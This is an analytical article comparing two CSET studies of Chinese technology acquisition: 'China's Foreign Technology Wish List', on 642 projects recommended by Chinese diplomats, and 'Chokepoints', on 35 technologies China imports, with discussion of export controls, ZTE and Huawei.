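# China's Foreign Technology Wish List and Chokepoints: two CSET studies of the technologies China seeks from abroad

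## The two studies and the sources behind them

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organisation at Georgetown University in Washington, has published two studies of the foreign technology that China wants or depends on. Both studies are based on material that Chinese state bodies published in Chinese, and the two are easy to confuse.

The earlier study, *China's Foreign Technology Wish List* (Fedasiuk, Weinstein and Puglisi, May 2021), examined 642 projects that China's "science and technology diplomats" had recommended to Chinese firms. These diplomats are officials in Chinese embassies and consulates who look for foreign technology and partners willing to share it. Each of their published reports, called a "cooperation opportunity", describes a foreign company, laboratory or inventor that a Chinese firm might work with or invest in.

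The later study, Ben Murphy's *Chokepoints* (2022), covers 35 technologies that China had to import. The state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* profiled them one by one in 2018. A chokepoint technology is one that China must buy abroad and that a foreign supplier or government could cut off. CSET's *Summary of Chokepoints* lists the 35 in the newspaper's order. Lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon, come first and microchips second.

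### Who wrote what, and when

The Wish List is by Ryan Fedasiuk and Emily Weinstein, then research analysts at CSET, and Anna Puglisi, a senior fellow who had been the US national counterintelligence officer for East Asia. Murphy's Chokepoints is the study of chips, lithography machines and other import dependencies. CSET's staff page *Ben Murphy* dates it to May 2022 and shows no study called "Wish List". Any reference to a 2023 "Wish List" by Murphy about chips and lithography therefore mixes up details from several publications.

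Murphy is CSET's translation manager and joined after 14 years at the Central Intelligence Agency, in jobs including linguist, analyst and editor. The CSET role probably explains much of the confusion, because Murphy's name also appears in the Wish List. Fedasiuk and colleagues thank Murphy in their acknowledgments for translating "essential documents", including those in the appendices. According to the appendices, however, a company called Etcetera Language Group translated those documents and Murphy edited the translations.

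The dates also make the two studies easy to confuse. In May 2021, the month Wish List was published, CSET also translated an official Chinese summary of the 35 newspaper articles, again with Murphy as editor. The title of that translation, CSET's *35 Key "Stranglehold" Technologies* (2021), uses "stranglehold" for 卡脖子, which Murphy rendered a year later as "chokepoint", so the same articles go by two names in English. The headline of a news story about Chokepoints, The Register's *Revealed: the semi-secret list of techs Beijing really really wishes it didn't…*, adds to the confusion by using both "list" and "wishes".

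Two CSET publications from September 2023 are likely sources of the mistaken year. *CSET Analyses of China's Technology Policies and Ecosystem* (Daniels, 2023) is a policy brief that summarizes the findings of the Wish List, refers to China's foreign technology "wishlist", and credits the study to its three authors. The other is a translation that Murphy did edit, but it concerns a different kind of list.

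CSET's *China's Semiconductor-Related Export Controls* (7 September 2023) translates the chip-related entries in China's own export-control list. Export controls forbid the sale of a technology abroad or require a licence for it. The translation combines the Chinese catalogue of 2008, the government's August 2020 changes and further changes it released for public comment in December 2022. The 2022 changes had no legal force when CSET published the translation.

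The catalogue sorts technologies into "prohibited" and "restricted" without explaining the difference. The translators presume that nobody may export a prohibited item at all, while a restricted one needs the government's permission. Each entry has a code. In 054001J, which covers ways of making chips that withstand radiation, "05" means the control was first proposed in 2005, "40" is the industry, "01" is the item's number within that industry, and "J" stands for *jinzhi*, "prohibited". Other entries in CSET's translation restrict the design of cryptographic chips, and the 2022 draft would have added methods of preparing silicon wafers for solar panels. The catalogue covers technology that China already has, while the Wish List and Chokepoints both concern technology that foreigners have.

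### Why CSET works from translations

CSET is part of Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service and studies artificial intelligence, advanced computing and biotechnology for policymakers. It began in January 2019 with a $55 million grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. In a review of its first three years, CSET counted 165 reports and 357 original translations of documents from Russia and China.

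The reason is partly that other ways of studying Chinese policy have narrowed. Tanner Greer, who directs the Center for Strategic Translation, a separate translation project, said in the City Journal interview *Parsing China* that most archives are shut to outsiders, officials have stopped granting interviews, and even a visa is hard to get. Meanwhile, Chinese ministries, newspapers and universities still publish in Chinese for Chinese readers. Much of that material is dull, and hardly anyone in Washington can read it, but a translator who knows where to look can learn a good deal from it.

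This method is limited because public documents contain only what someone was willing to publish. Fedasiuk and colleagues concede that many of China's technology-transfer processes are "opaque by design", and they treat their list as a signal of intent rather than capability.

Even among published Chinese documents, lists as specific as these two are unusual. Chinese leaders often complain about technological dependence, but in general terms. In September 2020, President Xi Jinping told a group of scientists, "We rely on imports for some critical devices, components, and raw materials." The 2016 National Innovation-Driven Development Strategy includes the complaint that certain "key and core technologies are controlled by others", a phrase Xi also likes. As Murphy points out, policy papers and state media seldom identify the technologies or who controls them. "Core technologies" could mean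 almost anything, so these sources are poor evidence for anyone abroad who wants to know where China is exposed.

The 2018 articles in *Science and Technology Daily* are the exception because they name both products and foreign suppliers, such as the Dutch company ASML for lithography machines. *What China Needs*, published in June 2022 by the business magazine The Wire China, called the series "an unusually candid probe" into the weak links in China's supply chain.

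The articles were candid but hardly secret. The newspaper is published every weekday under China's Ministry of Science and Technology, and in September 2020, the same month as Xi's speech, the Ministry of Education posted a summary of the series on its website. But the articles lacked readers outside China. CSET presented Chokepoints as the first chance to read them in English, although it had translated the Education Ministry's summary a year earlier.

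The diplomats' reports were public too. The Ministry of Science and Technology has issued them in a monthly bulletin since 2008, and the diplomats work for that ministry's International Cooperation Department. Both studies therefore draw on publications linked to a single ministry. Calling either list "China's" may overstate its scope, because the armed forces, or the officials who run industrial policy, may well have other priorities.

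### Export controls, ZTE and Huawei

American export controls are the background to the 2018 articles. Under a licence rule, a company needs its government's approval before it can sell a controlled technology abroad. Buyers have to consider these rules too. One of the forms that the Chinese science ministry gives to firms seeking foreign technology, reproduced by Fedasiuk and colleagues, has a yes-or-no box for whether the foreign side is "subject to export restrictions".

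The US Entity List restricts exports to particular customers, whereas some other controls restrict a product whoever buys it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security maintains the list, which can include foreign persons, businesses, research institutions and governments, according to the American research organisation CNA (2022). A supplier needs a licence to ship goods covered by US export rules to anyone on the list, and the department often refuses, which can amount to a ban for the listed company. For example, listing prevented the Chinese memory-chip maker Fujian Jinhua, which US prosecutors charged in November 2018 with stealing technology from the American company Micron, from buying components, software or technology from US companies (Segal, 2019).

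A denial order goes further, because it cuts off a company's access to all US goods. In April 2018 the Commerce Department issued one against ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment and phones, for breaking the terms of a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. *Science and Technology Daily* called the order a "heavy fist". According to the newspaper's account, summarised in Murphy's appendix, *Key Details of the 35 "Chokepoint" Technologies*, it cut ZTE off from American and British microchips on which the company was "completely reliant". These chips, rated above 25 gigabits per second, send and receive signals in optical networks. ZTE was a huge company by then, but it could not find Chinese replacements for them.

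The order came in mid-April. The first of the 35 articles, on lithography machines, ran on 19 April, and the second, on chips, ran the next day with ZTE in its headline. The order probably prompted the series, or at least hurried it into print. Washington lifted the order that July after a new settlement, but it had already shown that one decision by a foreign government could stop a leading Chinese company from working.

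The United States next acted against Huawei, a larger rival of ZTE. Segal recounts that in January 2019 the US Justice Department unsealed indictments alleging that Huawei had stolen technology from the phone company T-Mobile and had a formal policy of paying bonuses to employees who stole confidential information from competitors. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, which meant American suppliers needed a licence to keep selling to it.

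The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, concluded in *U.S. Supply Chain* (2022) that American actions against Chinese telecommunications companies and the joint Western response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine had led Beijing to "hasten longstanding plans" for technological self-reliance. "Hasten" seems the right word, since the 2016 strategy, which complained about technologies "controlled by others", was already two years old when ZTE lost its chip supply.

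### How the two studies differ

Every article behind Chokepoints dates from the months just after the ZTE order, when editors were worried about the danger of being cut off. The reports behind the Wish List start three years earlier and continue past the Huawei listing, and they were written to find business for Chinese firms.

| | Wish List (May 2021) | Chokepoints (May 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Fedasiuk, Weinstein and Puglisi | Murphy |
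| Chinese source | Monthly bulletin of reports by science and technology diplomats | Article series in *Science and Technology Daily* |
| Years covered | 2015 to 2020 | April to July 2018 |
| Unit counted | A foreign project recommended to Chinese firms (642) | An imported technology (35) |
| Question answered | What did Chinese diplomats find on offer abroad? | What did China fear losing? |

LiDAR, the laser sensor many self-driving cars use to map their surroundings, appears in both and illustrates the difference. In 2018 the newspaper worried that China might lose Velodyne as a supplier, since the American company made the sensors in almost all the self-driving cars then using LiDAR. In 2019 the Chinese embassy in Israel recommended that Chinese firms team up with Innoviz, an Israeli LiDAR maker that might be willing to work with them.

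Such overlaps are not necessarily typical. The diplomats' bulletin also includes an automatic floor-cleaning machine, a product whose supply did not worry Beijing. A project could appear in the bulletin because a foreign firm wanted Chinese money or customers, so a listing is weak evidence that China could not make the product itself.

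## The Wish List: 642 projects recommended by Chinese diplomats

The process behind the diplomats' bulletin starts when the Ministry of Science and Technology asks companies and research institutes in China to fill in "partner search forms" describing the foreign technology they need. Fedasiuk and colleagues reproduce four blank forms, of which the one for technology cooperation is the most revealing. A firm ticks whether it wants mature technology, something not yet in production, or laboratory results. It can ask to buy a complete set of technologies for "digestion and absorption", to buy only the key know-how, to do joint research or to send staff abroad for training. This form also has the box about export restrictions, with no explanation of what happens if the firm ticks "yes". The firm must guarantee that its answers contain no state secrets, so the most sensitive military needs presumably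 reach officials by another route.

A separate recruitment form has fields for how many people the firm wants, whether it will consider only ethnic Chinese candidates, and whether recruits should bring technology, a project or funds.

The ministry keeps the answers in databases and shares them with its diplomats. It had 146 such diplomats in some 70 offices, according to China Daily's *China establishes technological cooperation with 158 countries, regions* (2017). They look for technology abroad with the help of Chinese professional associations, student groups and the United Front, a network of organisations through which the Communist Party cultivates influence outside the party.

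The United Front's role is the most worrying part of the account and the most thinly documented. The main example is a party personnel bureau in Hunan province, which in 2017 paid at least $178,000 towards research projects in nine countries and routed the money through Chinese universities. This is good evidence that party money reached foreign research indirectly, but the example involves no science and technology diplomat and no project from the bulletin.

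Besides writing reports for the bulletin, the diplomats work with diaspora groups to hold "matchmaking" events, where Chinese investors negotiate one-on-one with foreign businesses. A diaspora association in Sweden hosted one in 2014 that 400 European businesses attended. The Chinese consulate in Houston cosponsored a series from 2017 to 2019 that drew about 300 American businesses each year.

### The report on Carmell Therapeutics

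Fedasiuk and colleagues include a full translation of a 2018 report from the Houston consulate about Carmell Therapeutics, a spin-off from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The company was developing a putty-like material, made from human blood plasma, to help broken bones heal. Most of the report describes the material and its progress through clinical trials, and it reads much like a pitch to investors.

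According to the last paragraph, Carmell was seeking $20 million in a Series C round (usually a young company's third large round of outside investment) and wanted to set up a joint venture in China. The new company would handle product certification, production and clinical trials there. It would also have exclusive ownership of Carmell's intellectual property in China, along with the technology and sales rights. The $20 million was five times the $4 million Carmell had raised in its previous round, from investors such as BlueTree Capital Group and Keiretsu Forum Capital (Carmell Therapeutics, 2017).

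Fedasiuk and colleagues link this report to complaints by American and European firms that China coerces them into sharing intellectual property, and they conclude that the diplomats are "central to these processes". The Carmell report only weakly supports that conclusion, because according to the consulate, Carmell itself was looking for the joint venture. Chinese officials may have suggested the terms, or worded them to please readers at home, but the document contains no sign of pressure. Fedasiuk and colleagues also do not report whether any Chinese investor took up the offer.

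### What the 642 projects were

The bulletin published 642 projects in all from 2015 to 2020. They came from 335 "unique targets" (companies, universities, laboratories and individual inventors) in 37 countries. That is about 107 projects a year from roughly 140 diplomats, or less than one each. Either reporting projects was a small part of the diplomats' job, or much of what they found never reached the bulletin.

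Fedasiuk and colleagues sorted the projects by hand into the ten industries of Made in China 2025, the government's plan for upgrading Chinese manufacturing, with an eleventh category for everything else. The industries include aerospace, railways, farm machinery and new materials. Two of the researchers each coded half the reports. As a check, both independently coded the same 100 reports. They chose the same label for only 67, so each industry's share of the projects is best treated as approximate.

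Biopharmaceuticals and medical devices came first with 25 percent of projects, followed by information technology with 17 percent and advanced materials with 12 percent. Nearly one project in eight fell outside the ten industries, and many of those concerned water sanitation or air purification.

The projects fit Made in China 2025 well, which Fedasiuk and colleagues take as a sign that the diplomats were following the plan. The diplomats do have orders to implement it, but its ten industries cover so much of modern technology that a fairly random collection of foreign inventions would probably fit quite well too.

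The largest figure is also inconsistent. The study counts 190 biopharmaceutical and medical projects and calls this 25 percent, but 190 out of 642 is almost 30 percent, and 25 percent would be about 160. Fedasiuk and colleagues do not explain the gap. Daniels repeated the 25 percent in the 2023 policy brief and left out the 190.

The figure of 190 may be a broader count of everything related to biotechnology. That part of the study uses Drylet as an example, an American company whose wastewater treatment products would not fit well with medicines and medical devices. Or the total may have counted the 100 reports with two coders twice, which would make 742 labels, and 190 is 25.6 percent of that. Both explanations are guesses. Biopharmaceuticals would be the largest category with either figure.

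The study counted artificial intelligence projects differently, by searching project descriptions for 20 Chinese keywords. At least one keyword appeared in 171 descriptions (27 percent). Some keywords are specific, such as "deep learning" and "computer vision", but others are as broad as "automatic", "unmanned" and "prediction". "Automatic" alone would probably have matched the floor-cleaning machine. The study's headline claim that half of all projects relate to biotechnology or AI therefore depends on a broad definition of AI.

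Fedasiuk and colleagues write that diplomats "frequently" sought components and systems used by the armed forces of the United States and its allies, but they give no count. They decided against coding projects for military relevance because it is hard to predict, and they offer examples instead. In 2019 the Chinese embassy in Tel Aviv recommended Aeronautics Group, the Israeli maker of the Aerostar drone, which the American, Dutch, Polish and Mexican militaries have each operated. The embassy added that the company saw China as its main market for development.

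### Where the projects came from

Russia supplied 112 projects, the United States 77, the United Kingdom 62 and Japan 57, which together make up nearly half the list. In Russia the diplomats mostly picked early-stage work by state-backed researchers, and 40 of the 112 projects came from the Russian Academy of Sciences. Fedasiuk and colleagues think China treats Russian science as a "breadbasket" to take technology from rather than as an equal research partner, but they admit the exact nature of the cooperation is unclear.

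"China's Foreign Technology Wish List" also states that US allies hosted more than 70 percent of the projects, which can only be right if the figure includes the United States itself. More than 70 percent of 642 is at least 450 projects. Countries other than Russia and the United States hosted 453, which would leave at most three for the 16 countries that are not on the study's list of allies. Two of those 16, Finland and Indonesia, had at least four between them. The allies' own share was probably nearer 60 percent, which still supports the study's point that Washington would need to work with allies because most of the projects were in their countries.

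The Houston consulate referred 69 of the 77 American projects, more than any other Chinese diplomatic post in the world. Chicago and New York referred two each, and the other four reports do not specify a consulate. None is attributed to San Francisco, even though that consulate is the closest to Silicon Valley. Houston's staff also reported on companies far from Texas, including Carmell in Pittsburgh and Senstone, a Ukrainian voice-transcription start-up that had moved to California.

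After the Houston consulate closed in July 2020, Fedasiuk and colleagues found only one more American project in the bulletin, a virtual-reality therapy company in Massachusetts. Chinese interest in American technology surely did not collapse that month, so the country totals seem to depend heavily on which offices filed reports diligently. They are a poor guide to which countries' technology China most wanted.

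### A Belgian chip-equipment maker

In January 2016, for example, Chinese diplomats in Belgium recommended that firms team up with Leuven Instruments, a Belgian supplier of chip-making equipment. Eleven months later, according to Fedasiuk and colleagues, Leuven Instruments and the Institute of Microelectronics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences jointly founded Jiangsu Leuven Instruments. The venture is headquartered in Jiangsu province and kept a research centre and a sales department in Belgium.

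*Leuven Instruments* (Mertens, 2020) gives 2017 as the company's founding date, but the company joined SEMI, a chip-industry association, on 23 November 2016, according to SEMI's membership page, *Jiangsu Leuven Instruments Co., Ltd*.

The venture makes etching machines, which remove material from a silicon wafer to leave the pattern of a circuit. It specialised in etching magnetic materials, which are used in a type of computer memory, and raised $14.1 million from investors in April 2020. Shanghai University later agreed to buy one of its plasma etchers for 2.95 million yuan, in a contract apparently from 2025 (*上海大学半导体显示用电感耦合等离子体刻蚀设备的合同*).

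In this case, a diplomat's recommendation preceded the founding of a Chinese company that makes chip equipment in China, but it is harder to say whether the recommendation played any part. Fedasiuk and colleagues do not show that the diplomats introduced the partners to each other. The venture's chief executive, Kaidong Xu, has a doctorate in chemistry from the University of Leuven and may well have had contacts on both sides long before the embassy wrote its report.

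### How many companies made a deal?

Cases like this one were chosen as illustrations. For a fairer test, *China's Foreign Technology Wish List* investigates a random sample of 30 of the 81 projects from 2015 and 2016 that belonged to companies. It leaves out universities and state laboratories because there was no systematic way to check whether researchers there were sharing information with China, whereas companies usually announce their deals.

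CSET looked for signs that a company had sold equity to a Chinese firm, formed a joint venture, licensed its technology or "otherwise exposed" its intellectual property, for example by attending a conference sponsored by the Chinese state. Fourteen companies showed such signs, eight did not, and there was too little information to tell for the remaining eight. In its summary, CSET reports that "about half" of the companies formed partnerships or exposed their intellectual property after diplomats identified them.

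The study includes a table of the evidence for all 14, and some of it is very weak. The last column below applies a stricter rule, which requires a deal with a Chinese party dated after the diplomats' report. That column is this report's count, not CSET's.

| Company | Diplomats' report | Evidence in the study | Later deal with a Chinese party? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drylet (US) | Sept 2016 | Agreement with a Nanjing utilities group, Nov 2017 | Yes |
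| EcoTech (France) | Mar 2015 | Press release on Chinese licensing and manufacturing deals, May 2017 | Yes |
| BioGenerator (Canada) | Jan 2016 | Affiliate's $30 million deal with Huadong Medicine, July 2019 | Yes |
| RUSNANO (Russia) | Dec 2016 | Russia-China fund invests in a subsidiary, June 2019 | Yes |
| Hanpak (Ireland) | Jan 2016 | Chief executive mentions a Chinese production licence, Feb 2019 | Yes |
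| BlueGreen (Israel) | Nov 2016 | Partnership to clean a lake in Hunan, 2018 | Yes |
| Goodtech (Norway) | 21 Oct 2015 | Chinese company buys it, 16 Oct 2015 | No, five days too early |
| Orbital Traction (US) | Dec 2016 | Seeks $20 million at a matchmaking event, May 2016 | No, too early and no deal |
| Oberaigner (Austria) | Jan 2016 | Presents an aircraft concept in Shanghai, Sept 2012 | No, too early and no deal |
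| RotaChrom (Hungary) | Jan 2016 | Exhibits at a trade fair in China, June 2019 | No deal |
| GREENCOMM (South Korea) | Sept 2016 | Attends a conference in Chengdu, Dec 2016 | No deal |
| Tribosonics (UK) | Jan 2015 | A developer takes a job in Shenzhen, July 2016 | No deal |
| CYBERNET (Japan) | May 2015 | Subsidiary opens a Shanghai branch, May 2016; sensor sales to Chinese firms grow | No, sales only |
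| DENSO (Japan) | Mar 2015 | Expands its own technical centre in Shanghai, 2015 | No Chinese partner |

About six companies remain, a fifth of the 30 and roughly a quarter of the 22 with enough information. Some of these are debatable. EcoTech's date comes from a press release and Hanpak's from an interview, so the deals could be older. BioGenerator qualifies only through an affiliate, and RUSNANO only through a subsidiary. Drylet and BlueGreen, both of which clean water, are the clearest cases.

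The Tribosonics entry is probably the weakest. A software developer who had worked on the company's film-thickness sensor moved to Shenzhen to manage products for an e-commerce business. The developer may have taken useful knowledge along, but the study contains no evidence of it.

The study also describes CYBERNET as a Japanese company that does research for the US Office of Naval Research, but its sources seem to belong to two companies, CYBERNET Systems Corporation and Japan's Cybernet Systems Co., Ltd. The first is probably the one that does the navy work.

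The stricter rule may also be too harsh. Some companies never announce their deals, so a few of the eight unknown cases could include unannounced ones. Fedasiuk and colleagues acknowledge that in a few cases the diplomats' report came after the event. They suggest that the diplomats may have been slow to publish or may have been building on an existing relationship. If slow publication explains the Goodtech case, the diplomats may have helped bring about an outright purchase, the most complete transfer of the 14.

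A bigger problem is that the test has no comparison group. Plenty of technology companies did business in China in those years without any help from a consulate. To measure what the diplomats added, someone would have to check how many similar companies that never appeared in the bulletin also made Chinese deals. Even that comparison could overstate the diplomats' effect, because they tended to report on companies already looking for Chinese partners, which are more likely to find one. The evidence supports the claim that some of the companies the diplomats recommended later did business with China, which is weaker than Fedasiuk and colleagues' conclusion that the diplomats are "demonstratively effective" at gaining access to foreign technology.

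### Wanted by China, or on offer to it?

Despite the title of *China's Foreign Technology Wish List*, many entries look more like advertisements than things China had decided it wanted. The Greek drug company UniPharma was "looking for Chinese partners and distribution agents". Senstone wanted $2 million in convertible bonds, and an American drilling company wanted $10 million from Chinese investors. Carmell wanted five times what it had raised in its previous round.

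The partner search forms would make a better wish list because Chinese firms use them to state what they lack. But Fedasiuk and colleagues had only blank copies, and they do not match any project in the bulletin to a firm's request. The diplomats may have looked for what firms had requested or passed on whatever foreign companies brought to them, and they probably did both. A diplomat still had to think each project worth sending home, so the list is some evidence of Chinese interests, as well as of what foreigners were willing to sell.

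*China's Foreign Technology Wish List* rightly cautions against reading capability into the list, since a diplomat's recommendation is no evidence that a Chinese firm could obtain the technology or master it. With so many sellers among the entries, the list is also an uncertain guide to intent, at least for any single project.

Fedasiuk and colleagues argue more broadly that private Chinese firms can find investments more easily and get better terms than foreign competitors because a ministry scouts for them through embassies and state information-gathering. They think this sets China apart from "most other countries". It may, but they cite no comparison with other countries' practices. Many governments post science attachés and trade officers abroad, partly to help companies from home. China may differ in having the whole chain, from a firm's request in a ministry database to a consulate's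 report and a matchmaking event. Fedasiuk and colleagues document each of those steps, but they do not follow a single request through all of them.

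## Chokepoints: 35 technologies China said it had to import

*Science and Technology Daily* ran the 35 articles from 19 April 2018, days after the ZTE order, to 3 July, starting each on the front page.

The newspaper's editor-in-chief, Liu Yadong, explained the series in a speech in Beijing on 21 June, the day the 29th article appeared. The event was called "Where Are Our Bottlenecks?", according to China Media Project's *This Week in China's Media*. Liu mainly complained about boasting. State media had promoted high-speed rail, electronic payments, bike sharing and online shopping as China's "four new great inventions", although none originated in China, according to the South China Morning Post's *China must stop fooling itself it is a world leader*. Liu said the people behind such hype had "fooled the leadership, the public and even themselves". When the series began, the patriotic documentary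 *Amazing China* was popular in cinemas, and Liu wanted the public to hear about the areas "where China is not amazing, and is enslaved to others".

Liu also thought boasting was bad diplomacy because it encouraged talk of a "China threat", according to The China Project's *China should stop exaggerating its technological advancements, says state-owned newspaper editor* (2018). The government seems to have shared this worry, as it reportedly told local media to play down Made in China 2025 during its trade dispute with the United States. Even the nationalist Global Times praised Liu's speech. Because Liu wanted to discourage boasting and the government wanted to look less threatening, Liu had little reason to understate China's weaknesses, and the series may exaggerate some of them.

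### What a state newspaper can show

The science ministry oversees the newspaper, so the series is good evidence of what officials would let engineers and managers say in public, but weaker evidence of what the government had decided to do.

Naughton, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Decoding China's Technology and Industrial Policy*, call the newspaper's list the most complete and concrete one published. But they describe internal lists at several agencies, which change constantly and are closed to outsiders. In 2020 the head of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Bai Chunli, revealed that the academy had its own list of bottleneck technologies. It overlaps with the newspaper's in a few cases, such as lithography and steel for ball bearings. The state's main funder of basic research also paid for an expert team on chokepoints in 2019, according to the Jamestown Foundation. This suggests that the 35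 articles had not settled which technologies were chokepoints.

The Education Ministry's summary later gave the articles some official standing. The state broadcaster CGTN still used the 35 technologies as a starting point for an account of Chinese progress in *The Art of Governance* (2026).

The ministry's summary, which CSET translated, cuts each article to about a paragraph and drops the experts' names. This can make one person's opinion look like an established fact. According to the summary, for example, China needs at least ten to twenty years to catch up in medical imaging components. In the original article, that estimate came from Wang Kun, a researcher whose laboratory was developing a different kind of imaging machine, and it applied to companies starting from scratch.

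### Murphy's table

Murphy went back to the full articles. The *Appendix* has a row for each article, with columns for the leading foreign suppliers, the Chinese developers, the experts quoted, China's difficulties and its efforts to catch up. Murphy puts an expert's name before each of that expert's claims, and "S&T Daily" before claims that seem to be the reporter's own. Square brackets mark CSET's comments.

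This layout shows that some of the evidence is thin, since seven of the 35 articles quote only one person. The table contains what people told the newspaper, without independent verification.

Murphy also assigns each technology to an area of application:

| Area | Number | Technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Electronics | 11 | Lithography machines; microchips; operating systems; vacuum evaporators for OLED screens; radio-frequency components; capacitors and resistors; EDA software; indium tin oxide targets; photoresists; microspheres; database management systems |
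| Aerospace | 6 | Engine housings; airworthiness standards; landing-gear steel; aviation design software; epoxy for carbon fibre; stainless steel for rocket engines |
| Advanced manufacturing | 5 | Touch sensors for robots; robot algorithms; bearing steel; high-pressure piston pumps; ultra-precision polishing |
| Biology and medicine | 4 | Reagents for iCLIP, a method of mapping where proteins bind to RNA; transmission electron microscopes; scanning electron microscopes; medical imaging components |
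| Vehicles | 4 | LiDAR; diesel fuel injection systems; fuel cell materials; lithium battery separators |
| Infrastructure | 3 | Heavy-duty gas turbines; milling cutters for rail maintenance; main bearings for tunnel boring machines |
| Underwater | 2 | Connectors; welding power sources |

The United States appears among the leading suppliers in 24 rows and Japan in 18. In ten rows, including those for lithography machines and photoresists, all the listed suppliers are outside the United States.

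CSET concludes that the most acute chokepoints are technologies dominated by one or a few companies in the United States or "other like-minded democracies," particularly high-end electronic components and special steels. The table mostly supports this, though the article on steel for rocket engines identifies no foreign company or country.

### The chip technologies in 2018

Five of the 35 articles are most directly about making chips. The first, on lithography machines, reported that the best Chinese machine in an exhibition of achievements from 2011 to 2015 had a precision of 90 nanometres (billionths of a metre). According to the summary that CSET translated, that was good enough for the Pentium 4 processor of 2004, while foreign machines had reached "a dozen or so" nanometres. The Chinese figure was a few years old by 2018, so the gap may have been somewhat smaller by then.

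A lithography machine has two moving tables, one carrying the pattern and the other the surface to be printed, and they must stay synchronised to within 2 nanometres. It also needs extremely precise lenses, which ASML got from the German company Zeiss. According to the newspaper, Zeiss needed "decades, if not centuries" of manufacturing experience to make them.

He Rongming, general manager of Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, recalled an ASML engineer saying that the Chinese could not copy ASML's machines even with the blueprints. The remark is second-hand, but it fits the rest of the article. Much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, meaning experienced workers have it but nobody has fully written it down.

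The smallest features on Chinese chips were 28 nanometres, compared with 10 nanometres on the most advanced chips in mass production abroad, a gap of two generations. Chinese lithography machines could only reach 90 nanometres, so the factories making 28-nanometre chips presumably used imported machines. Zhang Sishen, who managed a Chinese chip company, said China also imported 90 percent of the equipment for making single-crystal wafers, the discs on which chips are built. Bao Yungang, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, estimated that current chips had taken 10,000 person-years of experience to mature.

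Some claims about chips are less reliable. According to the Education Ministry's summary, China's share of the chips in computer systems and several other fields was "zero". This can hardly be literally true, since China had its own Loongson processors. The original article also included the hopeful claim that by 2014 these processors were at least as fast as some Pentium 4 models, which were roughly ten years old by then.

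Three companies (Cadence, Synopsys and Mentor) took 70 percent of the world's EDA software revenue. Chinese programs worked well for analog and custom circuits but could not handle large digital circuits, which require fully automatic layout tools. Chinese suppliers also had fewer users, so they got less feedback to help them improve. Murphy labels this row "EDA software", but the article's headline refers more broadly to "core industrial software", which probably explains why the suppliers include SAP, a German company best known for business software.

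Photoresists are the light-sensitive coatings on which lithography machines print. The Japanese companies TOK, JSR, Sumitomo Chemical and Shin-Etsu Chemical led the market. The article's headline refers to China's semiconductor industry, but most of its evidence is about screens. BOE, a large Chinese screen maker, still bought foreign photoresists for its high-end panels, and the colour pastes used in photoresists came from Japan. The article is therefore a poor guide to China's position in photoresists for advanced chips.

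Ultra-precision polishing gives wafers and other parts an extremely smooth surface. American polishing equipment sold to China cost over $1.5 million on average, and in June 2018 the order books were full until the end of 2019. In 2011, a Chinese team had invented a polishing material that outperformed traditional foreign ones in production tests. But China still could not make good enough polishing discs, the core component of the machines, and it could not tell from the foreign discs it bought what they contained or how to make them.

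### Why China kept importing

CSET attributes many of these dependencies to Chinese companies preferring trusted foreign suppliers to untested or poor domestic ones. Seafloor observation networks, for example, need "wet-mate" connectors, which operators can join under water. A pair cost between $30,000 and $120,000, and the American company Teledyne ODI made almost all of the connectors used to build these networks.

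A Chinese prototype connector was damaged in trials and never went into mass production. Yang Huayong, who worked for the Chinese manufacturer ZTT, said an oil company had told ZTT that Chinese firms "wouldn't dare to use" domestic connectors. The oil company's caution made sense, because a connector failure could cost it far more than buying a foreign connector. Yang had an interest as a would-be supplier, but his remark reflected poorly on Chinese connectors.

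Other articles describe similar caution. Banks would not consider Chinese database software, and some Chinese robotics companies preferred second-hand imported robots to new domestic ones. Each choice may be sensible for the buyer, but together they deprive domestic suppliers of the customers they need to improve. Li Guojie, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, made this point about chips and noted that the government itself had "wavered" over buying domestic ones.

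A second explanation is that results from universities and research institutes often fail to reach the market. In aviation design software, Chinese and foreign developers both started in the 1980s. Foreign companies kept upgrading their programs and made them easier to use. In China, only the unit that had written a program could understand it, and nobody improved the interface. By 2018 the government had organised research on such software, but the newspaper could find no Chinese product in circulation.

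Yao Weixing, an aircraft designer and professor in Nanjing, blamed the way universities judge their staff. Good software takes several years to develop, but researchers need good evaluations every year. Xiong Bingqi, an education researcher, said in Global Times' *Ministry of Education draws talent cultivation plan to break foreign tech 'strangleholds'* that many chokepoint technologies are already mature abroad, so working on them produces few of the papers Chinese scientists need for promotion.

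Patent data independently support this explanation. *Industrial technology structure and the bottleneck technique* (Liang and Gao, 2021) compared Chinese and Japanese patents for computer-controlled machine tools. Chinese universities concentrated on the control technology and Chinese companies on building the machines, with little connection between them. In Japan, leading companies dominated and combined both. The study covers only one industry, but the split matches what the newspaper's experts described.

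Two of the articles also blame foreign companies for cutting prices when Chinese rivals appear. CSET leaves this out of its key findings, and the evidence for it is weaker. The clearest case is indium tin oxide, which forms the transparent, conducting film on touchscreens. Factories make the film by knocking atoms off a slab called a sputtering target. China mined the best indium and tin and exported them to Japan, yet it imported about half of the 1,000 tons of targets it used each year. At $900 to $1,200 a kilogram, those imports cost roughly $450 million to $600 million a year.

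Chinese companies could not make targets wider than 800 millimetres, while foreign ones reached 1,200. They needed larger furnaces, and an imported one cost about $1.5 million. Target prices fell 90 percent from their peak, more than 20 Chinese producers suffered huge losses, and some disappeared. The newspaper accused "foreign monopolies" of pushing prices down. But Murphy's *Appendix* records no evidence that they did so to drive rivals out of business, and cheaper raw materials or too many producers could also explain the fall. Sun Benshuang, a professor who had worked on the technology, thought the lower prices helped by making it cheaper to start new companies.

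### Three ways to catch up

CSET identifies homegrown innovation, reverse engineering and corporate acquisitions as China's main routes to import substitution (replacing foreign products with domestic ones). Microspheres are the best example of homegrown innovation. These tiny beads keep the two glass sheets of a liquid crystal screen apart, and they must all be the same size. Japanese companies sorted them by size with sieves. Jiang Biwang, chairman of Suzhou NanoMicro, developed a way to grow them to a uniform size, which he says ended the Japanese monopoly on the technology.

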